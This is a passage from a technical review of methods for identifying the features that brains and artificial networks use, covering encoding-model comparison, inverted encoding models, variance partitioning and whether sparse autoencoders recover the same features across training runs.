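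Norman-Haignere and colleagues reply, with good reason, that one can test the assumption. Linear combinations of Gaussian weights are still Gaussian, so their method could have found reliably non-Gaussian weights only if something in the data was non-Gaussian. In held-out data, the weights for all six components were more skewed and had longer tails than a Gaussian. The researchers suggest this is because similar neurons cluster together, so each kind contributes heavily to only a few voxels. If so, the method may find spatially clustered features and miss others that are equally important to individual neurons but mixed evenly through the cortex.

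Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose the weights start out Gaussian with the same spread in every direction, and half of the voxels then have all their weights tripled, so that they respond three times as strongly to everything. The combined weights are no longer Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis of 1.92, but their distribution is still the same in every direction, so it has no special axes. ICA does not apply because the weights are no longer independent. A voxel with a large weight on one feature is likely to be one of the more responsive voxels, so its other weights are probably large too.

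Differences in responsiveness of this simple kind would not produce the skew that Norman-Haignere and colleagues found. They also tested the components' stability by repeating the analysis on random sets of 100 sounds, and the median correlation with the original profiles was above 0.95 for all six. But every repeat used the same voxels, so any chance skew in that sample would have reappeared each time. Finding the same rotation separately in a new group of people would be much stronger evidence that the axes are a property of auditory cortex.

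## Whether beating rival models identifies the features

Most researchers who use encoding models fit several to the same responses and draw their conclusions from the one that predicts best, rather than relying on sparsity or independence. Comparing models guards against what Kriegeskorte and Douglas call the "single-model-significance fallacy", which is taking a model to be supported because it explains significant variance.

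A significant linear correlation shows that two quantities are related, but not that the relationship is a straight line. If y = x², and x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best straight line still explains about 94% of the variance in y. Similarly, if a model predicts a brain area's responses to new images, the area carries information about those images, but a model with quite different features might predict the responses better.

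Kriegeskorte and Douglas recommend testing many models and measuring how much of the explainable variance (the variance that is not noise) each one captures at a given level of generalisation. Researchers should then test whether the differences between models could be due to chance. A model's lead that holds for new images shown to the same few people may not hold for people in general. To generalise to people, researchers have to predict the responses of new participants or treat the participants as a random sample in the statistical analysis.

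This is good advice, but a comparison shows only that one model predicts the data better than the rivals someone thought to include.

### Decimal features for a binary code

In *Practices and pitfalls in inferring neural representations*, Popov, Ostarek and Tenison (2018) ran three simulations in which they knew the true code and gave the encoding models features from a different code. The models still predicted accurately because the two codes were correlated.

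In one of their examples, an imaginary brain area represents the whole numbers from 0 to 99,999 in binary, using 17 voxels with one binary digit each. The researcher's model has five features, the decimal digits. The two codes can behave very differently. Going from 7 to 8 changes one decimal digit by one but flips the last four binary digits, from 0111 to 1000.

Popov and colleagues fitted the decimal model to 90% of the numbers and predicted the voxel patterns for the other 10,000. For each prediction, they ranked all 10,000 true patterns by similarity to it. On average, the right pattern ranked above about 70% of the candidates, compared with 50% for guessing. A researcher who saw only this result might conclude that the area uses decimal digits.

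The model predicts some voxels well and others badly. The voxel for the largest binary digit is on for numbers from 65,536 upwards. These numbers have a high first decimal digit, so a weighted sum of the decimal digits explains about 68% of the variance. The voxel for the smallest binary digit is on for odd numbers. The last decimal digit determines whether a number is odd, but the relationship is not linear. Odd digits average 5 and even digits 4, so the best weighted sum explains only about 3% of the variance.

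The decimal digits are therefore correlated with the true features but do not have the same span, which makes the mistake much easier to detect than the one behind the feature fallacy. The simulated voxels have no noise, so a good model should explain all the variance, and the decimal model explains far less. A model with the 17 binary digits as features would easily outperform it, but any 17 independent mixtures of those digits would do just as well.

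In practice, real data may be too noisy to reveal such errors. Fernandino and colleagues (2016) used ratings of how strongly words relate to colour, motion, sound, shape and action to predict brain activity for new words, with 61% accuracy. They suggested that the areas involved encode these attributes. Popov and colleagues point out that the areas might instead encode which words tend to occur together. Because co-occurrence is correlated with the ratings, the ratings would still predict the activity.

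They recommend comparing models from competing theories of the same subject, instead of comparing a model only with a weak baseline that nobody believes. They also recommend comparing each model with the noise ceiling, plotting its predictions to look for systematic errors, and testing whether shifting people's attention towards some features changes the results.

Each of these can expose a wrong model, but the comparison can still mislead when all the rivals are worse. In the number example, a rival whose only feature is the number's size would lose to the decimal digits, because size is a weighted sum of those digits, but this result would not show that the code is decimal. Shifting attention is more promising because it changes the brain's activity and not only the description of it. If attention boosts one component at a time, the pattern of change could favour particular axes, but researchers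 would need separate evidence that attention works this way.

### The dispute over inverted encoding models

Researchers sometimes compare two models as rivals even though one is an exact mixture of the other. This became clear in the dispute over the inverted encoding model, which runs the fitted weights in reverse.

The dispute began with an experiment by Liu, Cable and Gardner (2018), who showed people striped patterns at high and low contrast. Earlier recordings from cats had found that lowering the contrast weakens a neuron's response without widening the range of orientations it responds to. But the curves Liu and colleagues got from the inverted model were wider at low contrast. They then simulated voxels and found that weakening the neurons' responses, which lowers the signal relative to the noise, reproduced the widening almost exactly. Making the neurons less selective could also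 widen the curves. They concluded that a wider curve does not show that neurons have become less selective.

Sprague, Adam and colleagues (2018) agreed in *Inverted Encoding Models Assay Population-Level Stimulus Representations, Not Single-Unit Neural Tuning*, but replied that the method was never meant to measure single neurons. Very different groups of neurons can produce the same voxel response, so researchers should use the curves only to describe the population as a whole. They noted that Liu and colleagues had fitted a separate model for each contrast, so the wider curve could come from a worse fit, noisier test data or both. They recommended applying one fitted model to every condition, but accepted that the curves might still widen.

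Gardner and Liu then argued that the curves are not a unique description of the population either. The proof is a short extension of the earlier one for least squares. Given new responses Û and fitted weights Ŵ, the inverted model estimates the feature values as

M̂ = ÛŴᵀ(ŴŴᵀ)⁻¹.

If the researcher replaces the features M with ML, where L is any invertible matrix, the fitted weights become L⁻¹Ŵ. The new estimates are

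ÛŴᵀ(L⁻¹)ᵀ(L⁻¹ŴŴᵀ(L⁻¹)ᵀ)⁻¹ = ÛŴᵀ(L⁻¹)ᵀLᵀ(ŴŴᵀ)⁻¹L = M̂L.

L cancels when a model predicts voxel responses, but here one L remains, so the output contains whatever mixture the researcher chose. For the earlier image with both kinds of stripe at half contrast, the three voxels respond with 10, 12.5 and 5. Inverting the model with set A gives feature values of 5 and 2.5, while set B gives 5 and −2.5. Gardner and Liu filled L with random numbers and got random-looking curves, which they could turn back into the usual ones by multiplying by L⁻¹.

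They recommend estimating the stimulus instead, using a Bayesian method that calculates the probability of each possible orientation given the measured responses. In their simulations, the resulting curve had a single peak at the true orientation even when the model's features had two peaks. This is a better way to measure how much the responses reveal about the stimulus, but it does not show which features the brain uses.

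Sprague and colleagues pointed out in their 2019 reply that the Bayesian method also depends on choices, especially about the noise. More importantly for comparing models, they warned that a clear peak in the curve for orientation does not prove that the voxels represent orientation. In human visual cortex, a voxel's preferred orientation partly depends on which part of the visual field it responds to, so a coarse map of position could produce the same peak.

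The single-peaked and two-peaked models in Gardner and Liu's simulation always fit equally well, but a comparison can distinguish models whose features are not mixtures of each other. Gardner and Liu cite Brouwer and Heeger (2009), who compared a model with six hue features to one with four features based on opposing signals from the eye's colour receptors. The hue model fitted responses in area hV4 of visual cortex better. This is evidence against the four features and any mixtures of them, although six mixtures of the hue features would have fitted just as well as the hue features themselves.

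Researchers can also use the inverted model without interpreting its curves literally. Two theories of why the brain encodes orientation unevenly predict the same errors in people's judgements. In one, neurons that prefer horizontal or vertical are more selective, and in the other, there are more of them. *Neural tuning instantiates prior expectations in the human visual system* (2023) describes simulating EEG signals from both kinds of population and applying the same inverted model to the simulated and real signals. The choice of features then affects both sides of the comparison equally, so differences between the simulated and real results help distinguish the theories.

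### Testing the comparison on a known system

The best way to test model comparison is to try it on a system whose workings are known. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) did this in *System Identification of Neural Systems* because very different artificial networks predict responses in the monkey visual cortex almost equally well. In three of four visual areas, the standard deviation of scores across the networks they tested was only 0.016 to 0.023. In the fourth, primary visual cortex, networks built to imitate its known properties did significantly better.

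Han and colleagues replaced the brain with an artificial network and asked whether the usual methods would identify its architecture. The six candidates included convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, and a transformer, which uses attention to combine information from different parts of the image. In most cases, the correct candidate had the same architecture as the target but had started training from different random weights. The researchers used ridge regression to predict 3,000 units in each target layer from each candidate's layers, and scored each candidate by its median correlation.

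The correct architecture scored highest for most layers, but a wrong one scored higher for several layers in three of the networks. For example, CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections, scored higher than ResNet18 on layers taken from ResNet18, which has none. A researcher studying a brain in this way could wrongly conclude that it relies on feedback. These errors occurred even though the conditions were unusually favourable, with no noise and the correct architecture among the candidates.

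A second method, centered kernel alignment (CKA), chose the correct architecture for every network the researchers tested. It subtracts each unit's mean, treats each layer's second-moment matrix G as a long list of numbers, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists. CKA therefore cannot distinguish feature sets that are rotations of each other, but it did better here than regression. Some wrong networks still scored close to the correct one, and the margin grew when the researchers measured every unit instead of a sample.

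Neither method was reliable for the broader question of whether a network uses convolution or attention. Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers, leaving out the exact target architecture. This omission makes the test closer to neuroscience, where nobody expects any candidate to match the brain in every detail. For many layers, the two groups did not differ significantly.

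Photographs and realistic synthetic objects separated the candidates better than images of texture and noise did. This may be partly because there were only 135 texture and noise images, compared with at least 3,000 of each of the other kinds.

The experiment tested whether researchers can identify a network's architecture, not its features, but the results still show why a narrow win is weak evidence. Networks that compute in different ways can have similar spans and second moments, which are what the scores measure.

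*Encoding modelling for working memory research*, a 2024 conference abstract, reports a more encouraging result. In simulated voxel responses with many kinds of tuning and experimental design, comparing the variance explained by competing models reliably identified the true one. We should expect this when the true model is a candidate and no other candidate makes the same predictions. In real experiments, researchers can't be sure that the true model is among the candidates, and another candidate will make the same predictions if its features are equivalent to the true model's.

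### When the best score belongs to the wrong model

A comparison can also go wrong when the test data are too similar to the training data. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, studied a simulated zebrafish larva that turns and swims in response to moving stripes. They knew every connection in the simulated circuit and recorded 36 of its neural units. They used three kinds of visual motion for training and ordinary testing, and reserved a fourth for a harder test.

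A language model wrote and revised the code for hundreds of candidate models, guided by how well they predicted activity. The best candidate beat standard forecasting methods on the ordinary test by almost a factor of ten, but its errors rose sharply on the fourth kind of motion. The researchers found that it had largely missed the connections that carry visual signals from one part of the circuit to the next, and had replaced them with nonexistent connections within the later part.

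They then repeated the search with a wiring diagram that shows which units connect, but not how strongly or whether a connection excites or inhibits. The best model from this search predicted the fourth kind of motion much better. It also recovered which of these connections were excitatory and which were inhibitory, along with their relative strengths. Its error in the connections was more than 30 times smaller than that of the best unconstrained model.

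Part of this success was built in, because the diagram specified which connections to leave out. But the search did discover the signs and strengths of the remaining connections. The result suggests that independent evidence about anatomy can help identify the features a system uses in ways that better scores on familiar stimuli cannot.

Lueckmann and colleagues also ran the correct circuit without its visual input. It made larger errors than a baseline that always predicted average activity, because activity in the circuit dies away without input. With the input restored, the circuit's error fell to the limit of the computer's precision. A model can therefore score poorly because it lacks an input, even if everything else about it is right.

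### Brain activity before a word is heard

Nobody knows the true model of a real brain, but researchers can test an analysis by running it on a system known to lack the property they are looking for. If the analysis finds the property anyway, the same result in a brain is not good evidence that the brain has it.

Goldstein and colleagues (2022) recorded brain activity from people listening to a story. They could predict this activity from a word's embedding up to two seconds before the person heard the word, and the prediction was better when the word was easy to guess from context. They interpreted this as evidence that the brain predicts upcoming words.

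*Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues, 2026) offered a simpler explanation. Neighbouring words are related, so "Holmes" carries information about the "Sherlock" that came before it. Suppose a feature of the current word correlates at 0.2 with brain activity and at 0.5 with the same feature of the next word. If the brain responds only to the current word, the next word's feature will still correlate with that activity at 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

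The researchers first reproduced both findings in magnetic recordings of brain activity from three people who each listened to about ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. They then replaced the brain activity with the sound of the speech, measured as its loudness and its energy in eight frequency bands. Both findings appeared again, even though a sound recording cannot predict the next word. They also appeared when the brain activity was replaced with fixed embeddings of the words being spoken.

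Subtracting the shared information with linear regression can fail to remove all of it. Schönmann and colleagues subtracted from each word's embedding everything that the previous word's embedding could predict linearly. The resulting embeddings no longer predicted earlier embeddings, but they still predicted earlier sounds. The words themselves were still related, and as long as an embedding identifies its word, regression can learn which sounds usually come before it.

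This undermines the original findings as evidence of prediction, but it does not show that the brain makes no predictions. Schönmann and colleagues point to much other evidence that it does. They suggest using the stimulus as a benchmark, so that evidence of prediction would have to exceed what the sound or the word embeddings can produce. Only a result above this benchmark would be informative, because brain recordings are much noisier than the stimulus. In *Language Models*, a commentary on the work, Antonello calls for experiments that test causes directly, since encoding models alone find only correlations.

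### Variance partitioning

Researchers often try to separate correlated explanations by variance partitioning. They fit each feature set alone, then fit both together, and compare how much variance the three models explain in new data. For example, features for movement might explain 25% of the variance in a voxel's responses to films, features for faces 30%, and both together 40%. The calculation is then:

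| | Calculation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Unique to faces | 40% − 25% | 15% |
| Unique to movement | 40% − 30% | 10% |
| Shared | 25% + 30% − 40% | 15% |

The unique 15% shows that the face features predict something about the voxel that no weighted sum of the movement features can. Separating unique from shared contributions is more informative than comparing the totals, 30% for faces and 25% for movement, because it also shows that movement adds something. The shared 15% could belong to either set, and deciding which would require films in which movement and faces occur more independently.

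With least squares, all these numbers depend only on the spans of the two feature sets. If the spans are the same, fitting both sets together explains no more variance than fitting either alone, so neither has any unique variance. The method then correctly shows that the two sets predict equally well, but it gives no basis for choosing between them.

Unique variance can also mislead when researchers measure a property badly. Imagine a noise-free voxel that responds only to movement. The researcher's measure of movement is half noise, so it explains only 50% of the variance. The voxel does not respond to faces, but a face feature has a correlation of 0.5 with true movement and is unrelated to the measurement noise. Together the two features explain about 57% of the variance, which gives faces a unique share of 7%. More data would only make the researcher more certain of this false result,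 whereas a better measure of movement would correct it.

The same thing can happen when a feature set leaves something out. If a voxel responds to hands, which tend to appear with faces, and neither set includes hands, the face features may explain unique variance. Unique variance is therefore strong evidence that the other set is incomplete, but weaker evidence that the voxel responds to the features that explain it.

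### Choosing stimuli that separate the rivals

The most direct way to decide between correlated features is to find stimuli for which the models predict different responses. Kriegeskorte and Douglas give the example of a region whose activity distinguishes cats from dogs. The region might use the shape of the ears, the shape of the eyes or both. These features occur together in photographs, but researchers can make artificial images that contain only some of them and test whether a decoder fitted to photographs still works.

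Han and colleagues suggest a similar test for architectures. Some networks combine information from the whole image at once, while others start by combining only neighbouring parts. Researchers could test whether changing one part of an image alters the response to a distant part, instead of averaging prediction scores over thousands of ordinary images.

In the binary example, the best test uses the numbers 65,535 and 65,536. Their decimal digits differ only by one in the last place, so the decimal model predicts nearly the same pattern for both, but all 17 binary digits flip. A random sample of numbers is unlikely to include both, but a researcher who has written down the two theories can easily find them.

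How much a stimulus helps depends on how far apart the predictions are compared with the noise. If two models predict responses p₁ and p₂, and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², then n presentations change the logarithm of the odds in favour of the true model by an average of

n(p₁ − p₂)² / 2σ².

For the half-contrast image, sets A and C predict responses of 10 and 20 from voxel 1. With a noise standard deviation of 10, ten presentations add 5 to the log odds on average, which corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 150. Thousands of presentations of the three original images would add nothing, because the two sets give the same least-squares predictions for them.

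## Whether sparse autoencoders find the same features each time

No choice of stimuli can distinguish two feature sets that are fixed mixtures of each other. Sparsity can in theory, and researchers rely on it when they use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for an artificial network's features. If sparsity also determines the features in practice, training the same autoencoder twice from different random starting weights should produce the same features, but in many experiments a large share of them differ.

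### How a TopK autoencoder works

An SAE takes the activation pattern of one layer for one input, such as a word in a text, and rebuilds it from a few entries in a large dictionary. If x is the pattern, the autoencoder calculates

z = TopK(E(x − b)) and x̂ = Dz + b.

The encoder E gives every dictionary entry a score. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero. The result, z, is the code for that input. Each column of the dictionary D is a direction in activation space. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the selected directions, each multiplied by its score, plus an offset b. Training adjusts E, D and b to minimize the reconstruction loss, ‖x − x̂‖², over many millions of inputs.

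Suppose a layer has two units, and the dictionary holds the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). To score a direction, the encoder multiplies each of its entries by the matching entry of the pattern and adds the results. For the pattern (3, 4), the scores are 3, 4, 5 and 0. With k = 1 and no offset, the encoder keeps only the highest score, 5, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) rebuilds the pattern exactly.

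In the notation of the encoding model U = MW, the autoencoder has to learn both the features in M, which are its codes, and the weights in W, which are its dictionary directions. The sparsity applies to M, so each input activates only a few features, although a single feature may involve every unit in the layer.

Real dictionaries are much larger. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, used 4,096 directions for a layer with 768 units and kept 40 entries in each code. Older "ReLU" autoencoders set negative scores to zero and penalize the sum of the code's entries instead of using a fixed k.

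### Accurate reconstruction with the wrong features

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which an autoencoder has the right directions but gets the feature values wrong. A layer with two units carries three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). For one input, the true values are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, which produce the pattern (0.5, 0.2). The autoencoder returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. These values reproduce the pattern exactly, but they make the first feature look strongest when it is the weakest.

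The second and third features partly cancel, so no method could recover their values from this pattern alone. Cui and colleagues prove that a simplified autoencoder, whose encoder is the transpose of its dictionary, generally fails to recover the true features unless they are extremely sparse, with almost never more than one active at a time. Their proof assumes a particular arrangement of directions, and real features probably interfere less than those in this tiny example. But the example shows that reconstruction error can be zero even when the account of which features are active is wrong.

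Researchers also judge autoencoders by other measures, such as how well a short description predicts when a feature is active, or how the network's output changes when they edit the activations along the feature's direction. These scores need a baseline too. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) on autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting positions. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several such measures. A good score is therefore weak evidence that training has found directions the network uses.

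### Training the same autoencoder twice

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order for both, and varied only the random starting weights.

The order of the entries in a dictionary is arbitrary, so the researchers had to match the features before comparing them. They paired each of the 32,768 features in one autoencoder with a different feature in the other, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once with the dictionary directions and once with the encoder weights. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7, both times. Only 42% of the features were shared. With a dictionary of 131,000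 features for Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, 30% were.

Adding more runs increased the share of features with a match only slowly. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in a given one still had no match in any of the other eight.

Many unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of this pattern predicted its activity with a score of 0.87 out of 1. Its closest available partner in the other run, with a similarity of only 0.10, responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Features that appeared in more runs had better descriptions on average, but a feature can be easy to describe and still not appear in another run.

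The overlap depended heavily on the settings. Larger dictionaries and more active entries per code reduced it, while longer training increased it. It was higher for ReLU autoencoders than for TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies of GPT-2, using smaller ReLU dictionaries, had found more than 90% of features in common.

In one of those studies, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask and colleagues found high agreement but did not conclude from it that the features were basic units. They trained a second autoencoder on the first one's features and found that it could break them down into more specific ones. A feature may therefore appear in every run and still be a compound. The researcher chooses the dictionary's size, which partly determines how finely it divides things up.

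In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about consistency. They argue that researchers should routinely measure it, and they report a score of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders trained on language-model activations. To compute the score, they also pair the features first, but then they average the absolute cosine similarity over all the pairs, with no threshold.

An average similarity of 0.80 and an overlap of 42% can describe the same result. If four pairs out of ten have a similarity of 0.98 and six have 0.68, the average is 0.80, but only 40% of the pairs reach 0.7. This is probably only part of the explanation, because Paulo and Belrose's pairs fell into two distinct groups, one of close matches and one of poor ones. Differences in dictionary size and training could account for some of the rest.

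Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect agreement. If two TopK autoencoders reconstruct the data perfectly, each dictionary gives every sparse pattern a unique code, and the data are varied enough, their dictionaries must match apart from order and scale. The difficulty is how much variety the theorem requires. For n features with k active at a time, it guarantees a match on a specially chosen set of

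k × C(n, k)²

samples, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n. For 4,096 features with 40 active, that is more than 10¹⁹⁴ samples.

Training may succeed with far fewer samples than the formula gives. For a simulation with 16 true features, three of them active in each sample, the formula gives 940,800. Song and colleagues used 50,000, and their TopK autoencoders recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard autoencoders. This ranking of the two designs is the opposite of Paulo and Belrose's. One possible reason is that the TopK autoencoders in the simulation had the correct dictionary size and number of active features, which nobody knows for a real language model.

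### The same dictionary with different codes

Nelson and colleagues point out that agreement between dictionaries is only half of what researchers need. Someone who wants to know which features are present in a particular sentence also needs the codes to agree. They call an autoencoder nearly identifiable if any two training runs, given unlimited data, satisfy

‖z − Πz′‖ ≤ ε₁ and ‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε₂

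for almost every input, with both error limits small. Here z and z′ are the two runs' codes for the same input, D and D′ are their dictionaries, and Π reorders the features and may flip their signs. The definition does not mention true features, so researchers can test it on any network.

They then prove that autoencoders can learn the same dictionary and still produce different codes. In the earlier dictionary of A1, A2, B1 and B2, the A pair and the B pair can produce the same patterns. If two entries can be active at once, one autoencoder could always use the A features and another the B features. The two autoencoders would have identical dictionaries and reconstructions but no active features in common.

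The proof uses an extreme dictionary of this kind, whose directions all lie in a space of only k dimensions. It shows that the problem can occur, but measurements are needed to tell how serious it is in practice. On Pythia-160M, Nelson and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.81 between the dictionaries of ordinary TopK autoencoders, close to the figure Song and colleagues report. To compare the codes, they divided the number of features active in both by the number active in either. The result was only 0.40, so about 23 of the 40 active features matched.

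This difference between dictionaries and codes helps explain why some accounts of SAEs sound much more encouraging than others. It does not fully explain Paulo and Belrose's result, although Nelson and colleagues cite that study as evidence of unstable codes. Paulo and Belrose compared weights, including the encoder weights, which determine the code.

Nelson and colleagues propose that the codes should agree if the dictionary roughly preserves the length of codes, but only for combinations of features that occur in the data. Each combination joins the features active for one input with those active for another. This is an approximate version of the classical restricted isometry condition, which covers every combination. Nobody can check the classical condition for a large dictionary, since there are about 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 features from 4,096.

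They measure how far a set of features departs from this by summing each feature's squared cosines with all the others in the set, then averaging the sums. Two features with a cosine of 0.6 score 0.36, and sets of 80 random directions in 768 dimensions would score about 0.10. The ordinary Pythia dictionary scored 0.18. Adding the measure to the training loss as a penalty lowered the score to 0.11, so features that are active together were almost as distinct as random directions.

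If two autoencoders meet this condition and have low reconstruction error, and the data contain sufficiently varied combinations of features, their dictionaries and codes must nearly agree. The remaining disagreement shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. When Nelson and colleagues later formalised their proofs in the proof checker Lean, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, they found the assumption about variety was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one. The result is also limited in practice because reconstruction errors on real activations are far from zero. For Pythia-160M they were around 15–18% of the pattern's squared length.

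The researchers made three changes to the ordinary design, one after another. They allowed negative entries in the codes, then added the penalty, then replaced the encoder with one that works in several steps. They tested each version on Pythia-160M and on DINOv2, a vision model:

| | Pythia: dictionary similarity | Pythia: code overlap | Pythia: reconstruction error | DINOv2: dictionary similarity | DINOv2: code overlap |
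|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| With negative codes | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| With penalty added | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| With multistep encoder added | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.148 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

The large gain on Pythia came from the simplest change, allowing negative codes. An ordinary TopK code cannot subtract a direction, so the dictionary often needs a second entry pointing the opposite way. Negative codes remove that need, and they raised the code overlap from 0.40 to 0.63, or from about 23 matching features to about 31.

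On Pythia, the penalty reduced the overlap between the encoders' codes. But when the researchers used a standard search algorithm instead of the encoders to calculate codes from the dictionaries, the penalty raised the overlap from 0.40 to 0.47. The penalty had made it easier to get consistent codes from the dictionaries, even though the encoders did not do so.

A single-step encoder scores each direction without considering what the others already explain. In the two-unit example with k = 2, it would keep the scores 5 and 4 and rebuild (3, 4) as (3, 8). The multistep encoder can correct this error because it works in steps. On synthetic data with randomly chosen feature directions, it brought the code overlap to 0.997. On both real networks, it gave the best reconstruction but the worst agreement, so better reconstruction can make the features less reproducible. Nelson and colleagues suspect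 that training settles into different solutions on different runs.

### Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth

Nelson and colleagues describe consistency between runs as a "bare minimum" for finding a network's true mechanism. If every run found the complete set of true features, all the runs would agree. But runs can also agree without finding the true features, because they can share the same bias. Principal component analysis, for example, gives the same directions every time on the same data, whether or not the system uses them. A sparse prior can give equally consistent results that are wrong, as it did when the weights were uniformly distributed.

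There is some evidence that SAEs make the same mistakes in different runs. In the simulation by Wang and colleagues, the features that ordinary autoencoders found had an average similarity of 0.57 to those from other runs, but only 0.48 to the true features. If each run's errors had been independent, its features should have been closer to the true ones than to those from other runs. This was the case for an ordered autoencoder, which learns its features in a fixed order of priority and scored 0.81 against the true features and 0.66 between runs.

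Agreement can also come from the training procedure. Researchers at Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in DeepMind's public Gemma Scope collection had started from the same random seed. Another group had used this collection to match features between neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose think the group's positive results probably depended on the shared seed.

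If a network has more features than the dictionary has entries, two runs could disagree because they found different subsets of the real features. A feature found in only one run may therefore be real, but the mismatch shows that at least one of the dictionaries is incomplete. This is a serious problem for a researcher who wants to list everything a network represents, but it matters much less to someone who only wants a useful detector for one property.

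### Sparse features in models of the brain

Some neuroscientists have adopted sparse features to address a problem close to the feature fallacy. Zeng and Gallant (2025), in *Disentangling Superpositions*, argue that word embeddings mix many meanings along correlated directions, so different combinations of meanings can produce identical predictions. The fitted weights then do not show what a voxel responds to. They convert the embeddings into a larger set of sparse, non-negative features that they call concept atoms. Using fMRI recordings of people listening to stories, they found that the new model predicted responses as well as conventional dense models. It also let them separate overlapping maps for time, space and number.

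Equal accuracy is what we should expect if the sparse features preserve the information in the dense ones. Suppose a dense model predicts a voxel as wᵀx, a weighted sum of the activations x. An autoencoder that reconstructs well makes x nearly equal to Dz + b, so

wᵀx ≈ (Dᵀw)ᵀz + wᵀb.

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the sparse features plus a constant. With enough data, a linear model of the sparse features can therefore predict as well as the dense one, whatever the brain computes. So could a linear model of another autoencoder's features, even if those features were different, as long as that autoencoder also reconstructed well.

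In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) used autoencoders that explained at least 95% of the variance in the activations of two language models. The unreconstructed part predicted fMRI responses with a correlation of only 0.031, compared with about 0.31 for the best layers of GPT-2 XL, one of the two models. *A Case for Sparse Positive Alignment of Neural Systems* (2024) reports a related result from a case study of face and scene selectivity in vision, where typical encoding analyses did not distinguish features aligned with the brain's tuning from misaligned ones.

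Guo and colleagues need evidence beyond accuracy to support their features, and they offer some. Before looking at their own results, they used three earlier research programmes to predict which of five language regions would respond to each of five kinds of meaning, such as emotion or location. They then tested the predictions on eight people who had each listened to about six hours of stories. The predicted and observed patterns had a rank correlation of 0.72. This is good evidence that the groups of features capture real differences between regions. It provides little evidence about individual features, since a different dictionary could divide emotional meaning differently and produce much the same map.

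A dictionary learned from a language model primarily describes that model. Even if every training run produced the same dictionary, researchers would still need to show that the brain divides meaning into the same features.

*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on this. Eight people heard 200 sentences, three times each, in a high-resolution fMRI scanner. The researchers averaged the activations of a language model, Gemma 2 2B, over each sentence and compared its 2,304 dense dimensions with two sets of sparse features. One set came from a "Matryoshka" autoencoder with about 32,000 features, which range from general to specific. For each voxel, the researchers selected a few features with lasso regression, which penalises the sum of absolute weights, then fitted a ridge regression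 on those features. Every regression also included surprisal, a measure of how unexpected the words are.

The Matryoshka features predicted responses about as well as the dense dimensions, while features from a more conventional sparse autoencoder did somewhat worse. Lasso makes this comparison more informative than ridge regression alone, because its penalty changes when the features are rotated. If the Matryoshka features were much closer to the brain's own components, one might expect lasso to select fewer of them than of the dense dimensions for each voxel. On average, it selected 18 Matryoshka features per voxel and about as many dense dimensions. This is a weak test, with only 200 sentences, and it shows no clear advantage for the sparse features.

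Lepori and colleagues emphasise how consistent the selected features were. They examined 160 voxels that respond to abstract meanings, 20 from each person. A feature for scenery had a negative weight in 156 of them, and a feature for emotions and relationships had a positive weight in 144. When the researchers split the set of sentences in half and repeated the analysis on each half, 11 of the 15 most frequently selected features were the same. For individual voxels, the overlap between the halves was only about 0.2.

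These checks show that the responses are reliable and similar across people, but they do not test the dictionary, because everyone's responses were described with the same one. If two people's voxels respond alike, the same procedure will tend to select the same features for both, whatever dictionary the researcher uses. The researchers repeated parts of the analysis with another layer and on two other fMRI data sets, but did not retrain the autoencoder from a new seed. Retraining it would show whether "scenery" and "emotions" still appear as separate features, or whether a different set of features predicts the same voxels equally well.

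Some of their other findings depend less on the exact features. The 128 most general Matryoshka features, 0.4% of the total, predicted responses in the language regions better than all the others combined. Any mixture of those 128 would span the same space, so the result would hold even if the brain used other axes within that space. The result suggests that the broadest distinctions in the language model matter most for predicting brain responses. Such distinctions may be easier to detect with fMRI anyway, because each voxel averages over many neurons.

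They also found voxels that respond to content about people, using a profile of ten features and no anatomical information. In the five participants with enough such voxels to analyse, 80% of the voxels that closely matched the profile lay in a region near the left temporoparietal junction that earlier studies had linked to thinking about other people's minds. The figure was 23% for voxels that the ten features predicted well but with different signs. The location is independent evidence for the voxels' overall tuning, but another set of features could also describe that tuning.

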